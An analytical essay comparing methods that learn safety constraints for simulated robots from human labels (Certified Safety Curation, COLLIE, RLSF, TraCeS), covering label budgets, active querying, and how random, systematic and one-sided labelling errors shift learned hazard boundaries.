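*Certified Safety Curation* varied the number of labels given to its labels-only filter. The filter was safe on 11 of the 15 tasks with 50 labels, 12 with 100, 11 with 200 and 13 with 400. The main method was safe on twelve tasks, but it used 1,000 comparisons throughout, so that result doesn't show what a person could achieve with 50 labels and no comparisons.

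A policy counts as "safe" here if its average cost stayed within the limit, which is 20 on five tasks where a robot must not move too fast and 25 on ten tasks where it must navigate around hazards. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit, and even policies trained only on truly safe trajectories may do so in up to about a quarter of episodes.

For comparison, imitating all the recorded data with no selection gave a safe policy on two tasks, while selecting with a correct label on every trajectory gave a safe policy on twelve. The first 50 labels, between 1 and 6 per cent of the recordings for each task, therefore provided nearly all the safety benefit of labelling every trajectory. The paper tested no label counts between 0 and 50, the range where most of the improvement occurs, so 10 labels might have been enough or might have failed badly.

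Ten of the fifteen tasks were safe at every budget. The table gives the average cost on the other five.

| Task | Limit | 50 labels | 100 labels | 200 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 30 | 27 | 50 | 11 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 28 | 174 | 21 | 82 |
| PointButton1 | 25 | 19.3 | 27.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 30.9 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 41.3 | 21.5 | 64.5 | 12.8 |

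On most rows, the costs don't fall from left to right, as they should if the number of labels were driving them. Swimmer's cost, for example, is six times higher with 100 labels than with 50. Each figure averages only three training runs, and those runs differ enormously on Swimmer and PointCircle2. With 100 labels, PointButton2 counts as safe by only half a point. The difference between 11 and 13 safe tasks is therefore too small to show that 400 labels are better than 50.

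Which trajectories were labeled mattered more. The paper compared the sets of safe tasks from independent draws by dividing the number of tasks safe in both by the number safe in either. This overlap averaged 0.85 but dropped to 0.61 for draws of 100. Two draws that each made twelve tasks safe, with nine in common, would have an overlap of 0.6. When the researchers kept one draw and retrained the classifier from different starting points, the overlap was 0.95, so most of the variation came from the labels.

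The comparison filter was also unstable, with the same 0.85 overlap across its own training runs. The instability is still a practical problem because a person with one set of labels doesn't know which tasks failed, and the labels-only filter uses every label for training, leaving none to check the outcome.

### Why one method tolerates fewer labels than the other

COLLIE became erratic at 20 labels, while the labels-only filter still worked with 50. This is partly because the labels cover different units, and a trajectory of 1,000 steps passes through far more varied situations than a segment of 20 steps. The two methods also use their labels for different purposes.

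COLLIE needs an accurate boundary because the robot explores right up to it, and an error there sends the robot into a hole. The labels-only filter only has to rank finished recordings by safety and keep the safest. It averages its scores over about a thousand states, so errors on single states mostly cancel out. Between 9 and 52 per cent of the recordings for each task were already safe, so the policy could copy safe behaviour without having to find the boundary.

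The tasks were also easy to judge from the state alone, as the paper argues. It found that on four of the five speed-limited tasks, the number that defines the cost had the strongest influence of any input on the scorer trained from comparisons. If a single number decides safety, a classifier doesn't need many examples to find it. A hazard that depends on several things, like a lane change that is reasonable at low speed but reckless in fog, could need far more.

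More detailed labels did not improve safety. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no label on each of 200 trajectories with the trajectory's exact total cost. The number of safe tasks rose from 11 to 12, which is within the usual variation, and the selected trajectories were slightly less safe on 11 of the 15 tasks.

Some of the failures have nothing to do with labels. Even when the policy imitated only truly safe trajectories, its average cost stayed over the limit on Swimmer (about 37), PointButton2 (about 33) and PointCircle2 (about 44), so no number of labels would make this kind of filter dependable there.

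The results for the smallest budgets may also have benefited from labels outside those budgets. The labels-only filter kept the same share of recordings as the comparison filter, and in the main experiments that share was estimated from 200 labels. Someone with only 50 labels would have to estimate it from those.

### Can comparisons replace the labels?

If people find it easier to compare two clips than to judge one, a designer might drop the yes-or-no labels and keep only the comparisons. *Certified Safety Curation* tested this by using held-out comparisons to set the cut-off between kept and discarded trajectories. The number of safe tasks fell from twelve to four, which fits the earlier point that comparisons alone can't determine where behaviour becomes unsafe.

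Keeping the top quarter of trajectories on every task, a share guessed without labels, worked much better and gave safe policies on ten tasks. It failed badly on Hopper, where only 11 per cent of trajectories are safe, so the top quarter had to include many unsafe ones. The policy's average cost there reached 60, three times the limit.

The 200 labels are useful here mainly for estimating how much of the data is safe, which doesn't take many labels. If the true share is 11 per cent, an estimate from 200 randomly chosen labels will usually be within about 4 percentage points of it. With 50 labels the margin is about 9 points, so an estimate of 20 per cent would not be surprising, and a designer who relied on it would keep almost twice as many trajectories as there are safe ones.

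The number of comparisons was easier to reduce. With 100 pairs, the share of selected trajectories that were truly safe fell by 0.12 on Hopper, the largest drop, and showed no measurable drop on several other tasks. But the clips still came from recordings that the researchers had sorted by true cost, and clips from unsorted recordings would often be much harder to tell apart.

### The cost in human time

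None of these budgets includes the time a person would spend labelling. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that the person watches at 20 steps per second and answers as soon as each clip ends. Real labellers would pause, replay clips and take breaks, so these estimates are minimum times for one training run on one task.

COLLIE's 40 segments total 40 seconds of footage. For the comparison filter, 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps take 2 hours and 47 minutes to watch, and the clips in the 1,000 comparisons add 50 minutes. The labels-only filter requires 42 minutes of viewing with 50 labels and more than five and a half hours with 400. For TraCeS, at 1,000 steps per trajectory, watching 2,700 trajectories would take about 37 hours and watching 5,800 would take about 80. Shorter trajectories would reduce these times, and a person could stop watching a run at its first violation.

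Continuous supervision takes more human time than any of them. A person who watched all 16 million steps of COLLIE's training, ready to step in before each fall, would spend about 222 hours doing it. Labelling a small sample avoids nearly all of that work, but the robot then falls into the holes during training.

The length of the footage also doesn't include the time a labeler spends waiting. COLLIE needs labels in eight batches spread over most of the training run, so someone has to be available eight times to watch five seconds of footage each time. The filters need labels only once, before the policy starts to learn.

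These figures give little reason to run COLLIE with 10 labels instead of 40. Using 10 saves 30 seconds of viewing but makes a badly failed run far more likely on Ant North. Training several robots on 10 labels each and keeping the best one would not avoid the problem, because someone would have to watch and judge each robot's behaviour to know which was best.

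## Which behaviour should be labelled when labels are few?

COLLIE's algorithm chooses which 40 segments of the robot's behaviour are labelled, rather than sampling them at random. This practice is called active querying, and the choice of segments can matter as much as their number. On the floor with four holes, 40 randomly chosen segments gave no better coverage than 10 chosen by COLLIE's rule.

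### Halving a line

In the simplest case, the states lie on a line of length 1 and are safe up to some point and unsafe beyond it. If a person labels n random points, the boundary lies between the last safe point and the first unsafe one. A guess inside that gap will be off by roughly 1/n, or about 0.1 with ten labels.

An algorithm that chooses the points can start in the middle. If the person labels the middle safe, the boundary is in the right half, and the next label goes to the middle of that half. Every label halves the interval, so n labels locate the boundary to within 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.001 for ten labels. Random labelling would take about 2,000 labels to make the average gap that narrow.

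The straight path from the middle of COLLIE's floor to the centre of the hole is 20 units long, so ten labels along it would locate the rim to within 0.02 units. But they would locate only one point on a rim about 75 units long. To find a longer boundary, Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, search separately along each of many parallel lines and join up the results. This still works well on a flat floor. If the labels are perfect and the boundary is as smooth as the rim, their formulas imply that the misclassified area shrinks like 1/n² with n chosen labels and like 1/n^(2/3) with n random ones.

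Each extra number in the state multiplies the number of lines. For a state of 20 numbers and an equally smooth boundary, by the same formulas, cutting the error tenfold could take about 3 billion times as many chosen labels, or 30 billion times as many random ones. These are worst cases. Whether the robot is in a hole depends only on its two floor coordinates, but an algorithm can't use that fact until it has identified which two numbers matter.

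The search can also miss a hazard that is separate from the main unsafe region. Suppose the line is unsafe beyond 0.7 and also between 0.2 and 0.25. The person labels the point at 0.5 safe, so every later query falls to the right of it and the search never finds the small hazard. Ten random labels would have a 40 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. Castro and Nowak's method has the same weakness because it assumes that each line crosses the boundary only once, whereas a line through a separate hazard crosses that hazard's boundary twice.

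Halving also needs a label for whichever state comes next in the search, but a robot can only show a person behaviour it has already produced. Early in training, that behaviour may include nothing near the boundary.

### Rules for choosing what to label

COLLIE selects segments for a person to label whose states are far from those already labelled. It draws candidate segments from the robot's past runs and scores each state in them by averaging its distance to the nearest few labelled states, adding 1 and taking the logarithm. A segment's score is the sum of its states' scores, and the person labels the highest-scoring segments. COLLIE picks the first batch at random because no states are labelled yet. It scores each segment separately, so all five segments in a later batch could come from the same unlabelled part of the floor.

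This rule uses Euclidean distance between raw states, although Luan and colleagues reject that measure for spreading labels. They also tried choosing queries by distance in the latent space, and suggest that this space may be too undeveloped early in training to guide queries on complex tasks.

RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, counts how often each kind of state has appeared in the labelled data. A state is novel if its count is zero, and a trajectory is novel if it contains at least a set number of novel states. After each round of training, the person labels all the novel trajectories. The requests dwindle as the robot runs out of new behaviour, and they stop when no trajectory is novel. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and would pick familiar states instead.)

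Exact repeats are rare when states are lists of decimals, so RLSF groups similar states. It multiplies each state by a fixed table of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the results as a short code of pluses and minuses. States with the same code count as the same state. The code depends on a state's direction but not its size, so doubling every number in the state leaves the code unchanged. If the state were only a position measured from the middle of COLLIE's floor, a point on solid floor 5 units out and a point inside the hole 10 units out in the same direction would share a code, and labelling one would make RLSF treat the other as familiar. Such collisions are less likely with real states, which contain many more numbers.

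TraCeS selects for labelling the trajectories whose cost estimates are most uncertain. Its network predicts a range of plausible costs for each step. TraCeS adds these up over the trajectory, divides the standard deviation of the total by its mean, and picks the trajectories with the highest ratios.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the verdict is in doubt. Suppose one trajectory has an estimated total of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a total of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.025. In TraCeS these totals correspond to acceptance probabilities of about 50 and 95 per cent. The ratios of standard deviation to total are 0.29 and 0.5, so the rule ranks the second trajectory higher, although it is almost certainly acceptable. This may help uncover hazards in runs that look safe, but it doesn't target trajectories near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable.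 Low and colleagues describe the score as a lightweight stand-in for uncertainty.

### Do the rules beat random choice?

Luan and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which states to label for COLLIE. The uncertainty rule picks the states whose shares of bad, neutral and good are closest to equal. The table gives safe state coverage over five runs.

| Rule for choosing segments | Ant Hole | Ant North | Ant Range |
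|---|---|---|---|
| Far from labelled states (COLLIE's rule) | 1149 ± 127 | 1333 ± 129 | 330 ± 110 |
| Far from labelled states in the latent space | 951 ± 237 | 1285 ± 256 | 344 ± 53 |
| Most uncertain | 1034 ± 468 | 1059 ± 79 | −80 ± 303 |
| Random | 634 ± 279 | 1258 ± 189 | 41 ± 130 |

COLLIE's rule clearly beats random choice on Ant Hole and Ant Range. On Ant North the two are too close to tell apart, which makes sense because almost any spread of labels will reveal such a simple boundary. The four holes in Ant Hole are harder to find by chance, because every run starts in the middle of the floor and a random sample of past segments probably contains too many from there.

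The paper describes COLLIE's rule as consistently better than all the alternatives, but the latent version does slightly better on Ant Range. That difference is far smaller than the spread between runs, and the paper's main results list COLLIE at 362 on the same task, compared with 330 here.

The uncertainty rule averages higher than random choice on Ant Hole and lower on the other two tasks. Its Ant Hole runs vary so much that its average there can't be distinguished from COLLIE's. Luan and colleagues attribute the rule's results to its refining the boundary it already has and neglecting unexplored areas. COLLIE's formula makes this neglect worse because it can give a confident rating to a state far from every label, and the uncertainty rule will then skip that state.

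Chirra and colleagues ran a similar comparison with whole trajectories. Their novelty rule generated about 1,950 queries on average, and they allowed each competing rule 2,000. One competing rule chose trajectories at random, and another chose those with the most uncertain states. Each used either a fixed number of queries per round or a number that shrank over time. Uncertainty beat random choice, a shrinking schedule beat a fixed one, and novelty beat them all. The paper shows the results only as curves averaged over three runs, so the size of the lead is unclear. Since the schedule alone made a difference, some of the lead may come from the timing of the novelty rule's queries rather than its choice of trajectories.

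Stopping when nothing is new also leaves the total open. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF on eight tasks, it used an average of 3,244 labelled trajectories on one of them and 15,227 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. TraCeS used 5,735 on Walker2d. (Some algorithms, such as SABRE, come with a proven upper limit on queries.)

For TraCeS, Low and colleagues labelled 1,000 trajectories on each of twelve tasks, choosing them either by their own rule or at random. Average cost stayed below the limit of 25 on all twelve tasks with their rule, but exceeded it on two with random choice. Those two were Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the average cost was 31.1 with random choice and 18.0 with the rule, and BallRun, where it was 30.8 and 24.3. They attribute the failures to large, concentrated violations in the early runs, which make it important to label the right trajectories.

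Random selection gave lower cost on five of the other ten tasks. Careful selection brought more reward on ten of the twelve tasks, so some of its extra cost may have come from earning that reward. But careful selection was needed on only two tasks to stay within the cost limit.

### The most useful questions are the hardest to answer

All the labellers in these comparisons were simulated and made no mistakes near the boundary, which favours any rule that selects borderline cases. In the halving search, the best next query is always in the middle of the remaining interval, so the queries close in on the boundary, where people are most likely to guess. With trajectory labels, a borderline query could be a run with 26 unsafe steps when the limit is 25, and few people would reliably tell it from a run with 24.

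A wrong answer does the most damage early in the search. Suppose the boundary is at 0.7 and the person wrongly labels the point at 0.5 unsafe. The search then stays in the left half, so the estimate ends up at 0.5 even if the other nine answers are correct. A wrong tenth answer would shift the estimate by only about 0.001. Castro and Nowak noted in 2008 that practical active methods often did well with a few labels and then did worse than random choice, a sign that the first labels had misdirected them.

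Rules based on distance or novelty are less exposed to this problem than the uncertainty rule because they spread their queries out, so many fall well away from the boundary. Luan and colleagues found that COLLIE lost some coverage on Ant North when labels near the boundary were random, but they didn't repeat that test with the uncertainty rule, which would probably have requested more of the unreliable labels.

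### How much of the advantage survives

If errors are equally likely everywhere, an algorithm can keep most of the benefit of choosing. Instead of discarding half the line after each answer, it keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary and queries the point that splits the total probability in two. When answers are right 90 per cent of the time, a "safe" at 0.5 leaves a 10 per cent chance that the boundary is to the left, so the search can return there later. For a version of this method, Castro and Nowak give an upper limit on the average error:

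error ≤ √2 · exp(−n c² / 2)

Here c is the chance of a correct answer minus one half, so 90 per cent accuracy means c = 0.4. At that accuracy the average error still shrinks exponentially as labels are added, and about 91 labels are enough to guarantee an average error of 0.001, compared with ten or fewer when every answer is correct.

Boundary noise removes that exponential gain. Castro and Nowak describe this noise with a number κ. At a distance x from the boundary, the chance of a correct label exceeds one half by an amount proportional to x^(κ−1). Accuracy therefore stays above one half right up to the boundary when κ is 1, but falls linearly to one half when κ is 2. They consider κ = 2 the most likely case in practice, because small errors in measuring the state blur a sharp boundary this way. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) also notes that labels are often noisier closer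 to the boundary.

Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary and 51 per cent of the time at 0.01. Distinguishing their answers from coin tosses takes on the order of 100 labels at the first distance and 10,000 at the second. Ten times the precision therefore requires a hundred times as many labels. *Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) gives the same rate for the error in the boundary's position. The table compares this rate with the other cases on the line, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last row follows from Castro and Nowak's rate for random labels.

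| Labels | Error in the boundary's position | Labels needed for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, all correct | 1/2ⁿ | 3 or 4 more |
| Random, all correct | 1/n | 10 times as many |
| Chosen, boundary noise (κ = 2) | 1/n^(1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Random, boundary noise (κ = 2) | 1/n^(1/3) | 1,000 times as many |

Choosing which behaviour to label still helps under boundary noise, but the learner improves more slowly from chosen labels with this noise than from random labels without it. In the long run, avoiding the noise therefore helps more than choosing what to label.

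Castro and Nowak's own error figures for κ = 2 are lower, at 1/n for chosen labels and 1/n^(2/3) for random ones. These figures measure how many more wrong predictions the classifier makes than the best possible one, so a mistake where labels are close to 50/50 adds little to them. But a robot that steps over the rim falls in however unsure people were about that spot, so the error in position is the better measure for a hazard with a real edge.

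As κ grows, people become unsure over a wider band, and the advantage of choosing which labels to collect fades. At κ = 10, Castro and Nowak's measure shrinks like n^(−0.56) for chosen labels and n^(−0.53) for random ones. If people guess throughout the band, labels can show where it begins and ends but not where the boundary lies inside it.

To reach these rates, Castro and Nowak's algorithm avoids querying points too close to the boundary. It runs the search on three grids of evenly spaced points, each shifted by a third of the spacing, and queries only those points. At most one grid can have a point very near the boundary, so the other two should agree, and the algorithm accepts a position if at least two searches agree on it. This uses three times as many labels as a single search. *Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning* (2017) points out that Castro and Nowak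 also assume the designer knows the relevant noise parameters in advance, which is unlikely with a new labeller and a new task.

Ramdas and Singh remove that requirement when the boundary is a point on a line. In each round, their algorithm spreads labels evenly over the current search interval and estimates the boundary from all of them. The next round searches an interval half as wide around that estimate. Because each estimate uses many labels, occasional mistakes do less harm than in plain halving. Both methods assume that errors are independent from one label to the next. Neither can correct a systematic error, because repeated queries would get the same wrong answer.

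## Which labelling errors move the learned boundary?

Random labelling mistakes make the boundary slower to find, but correct labels on similar states usually outnumber them. If the labeller makes the same mistake on every similar state, the learned boundary ends up in the wrong place, and extra labels only reinforce the error.

### How error rates shift the threshold

Suppose people label many states that look the same to the algorithm. Let h be the chance that such a state is truly unsafe. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the chance that a person calls a safe state unsafe, and m the missed-hazard rate, the chance that a person calls an unsafe state safe. "Unsafe" labels come from the hazards people catch and from false alarms, so their share of all labels is

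h(1 − m) + (1 − h)a = a + (1 − a − m)h

Gao, Yang and Zhou start from the same relation in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016). A majority rule calls the state unsafe when this share exceeds one half. If a and m add up to less than 1, that happens when

h > (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − m)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derive this shifted threshold in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. With perfect labels it is 0.5, as it should be.

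The threshold matters when h lies strictly between 0 and 1, which happens when the algorithm's description of a state leaves out something relevant. For example, an ordinary camera image of the pan of wax doesn't show how hot the wax is. On the floor with holes, the robot's position sensor might be imprecise. Suppose a reading 2 units outside the rim always means solid floor, a reading 2 units inside always means the hole, and h rises evenly in between. The table shows where the majority rule then puts the rim.

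| False alarms (a) | Missed hazards (m) | Threshold on h | Learned rim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | In the right place |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.86 units too far in |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.86 units too far out |

When people miss hazards and raise false alarms at equal rates, the threshold does not move, because the errors pull the share of "unsafe" labels towards one half from both sides. One-sided errors move it. Missing 30 per cent of hazards makes the learned hole too small. Raising false alarms on 30 per cent of safe states makes it too large and narrows the gaps between neighbouring holes from 4.3 units to about 2.6.

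A designer who knows both rates can undo the shift by comparing the share of "unsafe" labels with (1 + a − m)/2 instead of one half. This cut-off is 0.35 when m = 0.3 and a = 0. Natarajan and colleagues make the same correction by weighting the two kinds of training error differently, and they tune the weights on held-out data when the rates are unknown. They report over 88 per cent accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted. A designer could also estimate the rates from labels where the answer is obvious, such as in the middle of a hole, but people probably make fewer mistakes there than at the rim, so the estimates would be too low.

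Even a threshold of 0.5 may be too lenient, because it treats a missed hazard and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed hazard does nine times as much harm, the algorithm should call a state unsafe whenever h exceeds 0.1. A labeller who misses 30 per cent of hazards and raises no false alarms would label only 7 per cent of states unsafe where h is 0.1, so a majority rule would call all of those states safe.

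### The price of random errors

If the robot's exact position is known, it determines whether the robot is in a hole, so h is either 0 or 1. The share of "unsafe" labels is then a on solid floor and 1 − m in the hole. As long as both error rates are below one half, most labels are correct in both places. With unlimited labels, the majority rule therefore finds the rim exactly, even if the labeller misses 30 per cent of hazards and never raises a false alarm.

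In *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), Cannings, Fan and Samworth prove a more general result that allows error rates to differ from state to state. When every state is clearly safe or unsafe, it requires most of the labels at each state to be right, not just most labels overall.

Approximating the true boundary closely takes more labels when some are wrong. Lee and Barber (2021) explain in *Binary classification with corrupted labels* that if every label has the same chance r of being wrong, the effect is the same as replacing a share 2r of the labels with coin flips and leaving the others correct. At an error rate of 30 per cent, 60 per cent of the labels are effectively coin flips.

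The share of "unsafe" labels then differs between hole and floor by 1 − 2r instead of 1. Chance variation in a share shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed to detect the difference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)². The last column of the table applies this formula to a single kind of state, assuming independent errors.

| Error rate | Labels needed, relative to no errors | Labels for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
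|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 3 |
| 30% | 6 times | 15 |
| 45% | 100 times | About 270 |

Angluin and Laird introduced this model of independent random errors and gave a general upper limit on the number of examples a learner needs under it. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a limit that grows as 1/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between the error rate and one half. This is the same growth in different notation, and Castro and Nowak's error limit for the noisy halving search also implies it.

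By this rule, 40 labels with 10 per cent errors are worth about 26 correct ones, and 40 labels with 30 per cent errors are worth about 6. COLLIE was already erratic on Ant North with 20 correct labels, so uniform noise could remove most of the value of a small set of labels without biasing the boundary.

### Averaging many labels or copying the nearest

These calculations assume that the algorithm averages labels over similar states. COLLIE instead measures the distance to the nearest label of each type (bad, neutral and good), so a label can still have an effect when most of the labels near it are different.

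Gao and colleagues compare the two approaches under uniform noise. When each state takes the majority label of its k nearest labelled neighbours, the error approaches that of an ideal guesser as labels accumulate, provided k also grows, but more slowly than the number of labels. When each state copies its single nearest neighbour, the error with unlimited labels stays within these limits:

P* + (1 − 2P*)r ≤ error ≤ 2P* + (1 − 4P*)r

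P* is again the error rate of the ideal guesser. If every state is clearly safe or unsafe, P* is zero and both limits equal r. A copying method trained on labels with 10 per cent errors therefore misjudges 10 per cent of states, however many labels it receives.

With few labels, each error also affects a large area. Suppose COLLIE has a correct bad label at the centre of a hole and a wrong neutral label 4 units away, with no good label nearby, and that latent distance matches distance on the floor. At the wrong label, the weight w is about 0.98, when it should be close to 0. COLLIE also treats every state closer to the wrong label than to the correct one as more neutral than bad. Ten more correct bad labels placed 3 units from the wrong one would shrink the affected area, but the weight at the wrong label would still be about 0.95. A majority vote over the nearest 11 labels would then fix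 the error.

Voting over even a few neighbours removes many isolated errors. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 0.9 per cent. These figures hold only if the labels are independent and come from the same side of the rim. COLLIE gives all 20 states in a segment one label, so a state's five nearest labelled neighbours may all come from one segment and share its error. The vote would therefore have to count segments instead of states. But if only one labelled segment lies inside a small hole, four neighbouring segments on solid floor will outvote it and erase a hazard that the person labelled correctly. With 40 labels, a designer has to choose between trusting single labels that may be wrong and letting neighbours outvote a label that may be the only evidence of a hazard.

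Averaging over many labels protects only some classifiers from random errors. Cannings and colleagues simulated two overlapping groups containing 90 and 10 per cent of the cases, then flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. If the smaller group stands for hazards, 34 per cent of the cases would be labelled "unsafe", and about four in five of those labels would be wrong. Nearest-neighbour voting still approached the best possible error rate of 7 per cent as the number of labels grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it fits a straight boundary from the average position and size of each labelled group, and the flipped labels distorted both groups. It had performed especially well with correct labels, so a test on clean data would not have exposed the problem.

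Lee and Barber found that a few random errors can help some classifiers. When a straight line separates the two groups perfectly, a common training method pushes the classifier's confidence up without limit, and a small share of wrong labels restrains it. The errors help only while that share is small, and they help less as the dataset grows.

### Errors at the rim and errors that repeat

Suppose a labeller flips a coin for every point between 11 and 13 units from the hole's centre and labels all other points correctly. Both error rates are one half in that band, so the term (1 − a − m)h in the first formula is zero, and the share of "unsafe" labels is one half on both sides of the rim. The labels therefore fit a rim at 11.2 as well as one at 12.9. A method that copies the nearest label will produce scattered safe and unsafe patches in the band instead of a single boundary line.

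A labeller who leans slightly one way does more damage. If they call 55 per cent of the states in the band unsafe, regardless of where those states are, the majority rule eventually marks the whole band unsafe and puts the rim at 13. If they call 45 per cent unsafe, the rim ends up at 11, and the outermost unit of the hole counts as safe floor. A stronger bias would move the rim just as far with fewer labels. Chance variation can hide a slight bias when there are few labels, but the bias determines where the rim ends up when there are many.

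An overall error rate is also a poor measure of safety because it doesn't separate systematic errors from random ones. The labeller who believes that the hole has a radius of 10 calls every state between 10 and 12 safe. That ring makes up 31 per cent of the hole's area, so this labeller misses 31 per cent of hazards spread evenly over the hole and raises no false alarms. Another labeller could have the same record by missing 31 per cent of hazards at random. The learner can find the true rim with enough of the second labeller's labels, but it will learn a hole of radius 10 from the first labeller's, however many it gets.

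| Labelling error (true rim at 12) | Rim after unlimited labels and majority voting |
|---|---|
| 30% of all labels wrong at random | 12 |
| 31% of hazards missed at random | 12 |
| Coin flips between 11 and 13 | Anywhere from 11 to 13 |
| 55% "unsafe" between 11 and 13 | 13 |
| 45% "unsafe" between 11 and 13 | 11 |
| Belief that the radius is 10 | 10 |

Adding labellers can correct a systematic error only if most of them don't share it. Suppose five people each label every state. If two of them think the radius is 10, the missed-hazard rate in the ring is 0.4 and the majority vote still gives the true rim. If three do, the rate is 0.6 and the majority labels the ring safe. When a single person provides all the labels and always calls the ring safe, reweighting can't recover the hazard, because the labels there are the same as on solid floor.

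### False alarms by design

In RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, a segment counts as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, and every state inherits its segment's label. The label noise is therefore one-sided, since safe states can be labelled unsafe but not the reverse.

RLSF could in principle fit the segment labels directly, as TraCeS does, by multiplying together each state's estimated probability p of being safe. Over a run of 500 steps, even a probability of 0.9 per step gives a product of about 10⁻²³, and in a test by Chirra and colleagues the training updates either vanished or exploded. They therefore changed the part of the training formula that deals with unsafe segments:

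1 − p₁p₂…pₖ  becomes  (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

For a rejected segment, the replacement changes the probability that at least one state is unsafe to the probability that every state is unsafe. Most rejected segments contain some safe states, which the replacement treats as unsafe. However, taking logarithms turns the new product into a sum with one term per state, so the problem becomes ordinary classification of single states with some wrong labels. The replacement probability is never larger than the original, so the new training loss is an upper bound on the old one, and reducing the new loss lowers that bound.

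The best solution to the new problem is a simple count. If a state appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is

p* = g / (g + b)

RLSF gives a state a cost of 1 if its p* is below one half and 0 otherwise. With correct labels, a state in the hole never appears in a safe segment, so its p* is 0 and its cost is always 1. A state on solid floor may appear in 100 segments, 60 of which enter the hole at some other point. Its p* is 0.4, so RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1. In terms of the first formula, m is 0 and a is the share of the state's segments that are unsafe because of other states.

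Longer segments raise that false-alarm rate. Suppose each step has an independent 3 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe state in a 20-step segment then gets an "unsafe" label 44 per cent of the time, so most of its labels are still right. In a 40-step segment it gets one 70 per cent of the time, and the learned cost marks the state unsafe. Real steps are not independent, since a robot in a hole tends to stay there, but longer segments still raise the rate. Chirra and colleagues found a much larger overestimate with long segments when obstacles were small and contact was brief.

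### Why the overestimate protects the robot

RLSF's errors all run in one direction, so the learned cost can exceed the true cost but never fall below it. For any policy, the average difference is

learned cost − true cost = visits to safe states where b > g

The right-hand side can't be negative, so any policy that keeps its learned cost within the limit also keeps its true cost within it. For example, if the limit is 25 and a policy has a learned cost of 24, made up of 18 visits to real hazards and 6 false alarms, its true cost is 18.

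The proof requires that a person never calls a segment safe when it contains a hazard. It also requires every state to appear in the labelled data, because g/(g + b) is undefined when both counts are zero. No dataset can include every state in a continuous space, so a neural network estimates the ratio for the missing states, and the proof doesn't bound its errors there. Chirra and colleagues generated their labels from the true cost function, so their experiments don't test what happens when people miss hazards.

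Making the learned cost accurate as well requires the stricter condition that every safe state appears in at least one safe segment. Chirra and colleagues assume this when presenting the method, but only single-step segments guarantee it. A safe state that never appears in a safe segment makes the policy more cautious than necessary, but not less safe.

With RLSF's cut-off at one half, a hazard passes as safe only if at least half of its labelled segments are wrongly marked safe. If all labels were certain to be correct, the cut-off could be much lower, because a single safe segment would prove that every state in it is safe. Lowering it would remove most false alarms, but one mistaken "safe" label could then make every hazard in a segment pass as safe. Some of RLSF's caution therefore protects against missed hazards, although the proof doesn't include this benefit.

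This precaution reduces reward. In Car Circle, a simulated car earns reward for driving round a circle but must stay between two boundary lines. RLSF earned 9.4 on average over six runs, while the best run of the same training algorithm with the true cost earned 14.3, though comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the loss. With RLSF, the car still spent about 0.5 per cent of its steps outside the lines, where the limit was zero, so the training did not achieve the perfect compliance that the proof assumes.

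Chirra and colleagues tried to recover some reward by raising the limit on the learned cost by a fixed amount δ. In the example above, a designer who knew that 6 of the 24 units were false alarms could safely raise the limit from 25 to 31 for that policy. Larger values of δ improved performance in Car Circle. But the guarantee holds only if δ is no larger than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

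### Optimisation finds the missed hazards

A missed hazard can be far more dangerous than its share of the labels suggests, because the agent chooses where to go. For example, a robot on a floor of 55 cells, 11 wide and 5 deep, starts in the middle of the front row and must reach the middle of the back row. It moves one cell at a time forwards, backwards or sideways. A trench nine cells long runs along the middle row, with one free cell at each end. Going round the trench takes 14 moves, compared with 4 for going straight ahead.

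Suppose a labeller marks the middle cell of the trench as safe and labels the other 54 of the 55 cells correctly, so the map is 98 per cent accurate. A robot placed on a random cell would land on the mislabelled one 1.8 per cent of the time, but a planner that looks for the shortest route through cells labelled safe sends the robot into the trench on every trip.

If the labeller misses any one of the nine trench cells, even one off the straight line, the planner will go through it, because that route takes at most 12 moves and is shorter than going round. If the labeller has a 10 per cent chance of missing each trench cell, independently of the others, there is a 61 per cent chance that they miss at least one and the planner crosses the trench. A randomly chosen cell has only a 1.6 per cent chance of being a missed hazard, so testing the map on random cells would greatly understate the danger.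 A designer would do better to check the route the planner picks.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the labeller wrongly marks the free cell at the left end as unsafe, the planner goes round the right end instead, which also takes 14 moves. Only a second false alarm, at the right end, would leave the robot with no route.

Reinforcement learning searches less thoroughly than a shortest-path planner, but it also favours whatever earns more reward at no learned cost. Chirra and colleagues describe how this affects later labels. If the learned cost is too low somewhere, the policy goes there, the person sees the result, and the next labels can correct the error. If it is too high, the policy stays away, so the person gets nothing new to label there. They suggest this is one reason RLSF became overly cautious when they kept only about the last two rounds of labelled data.

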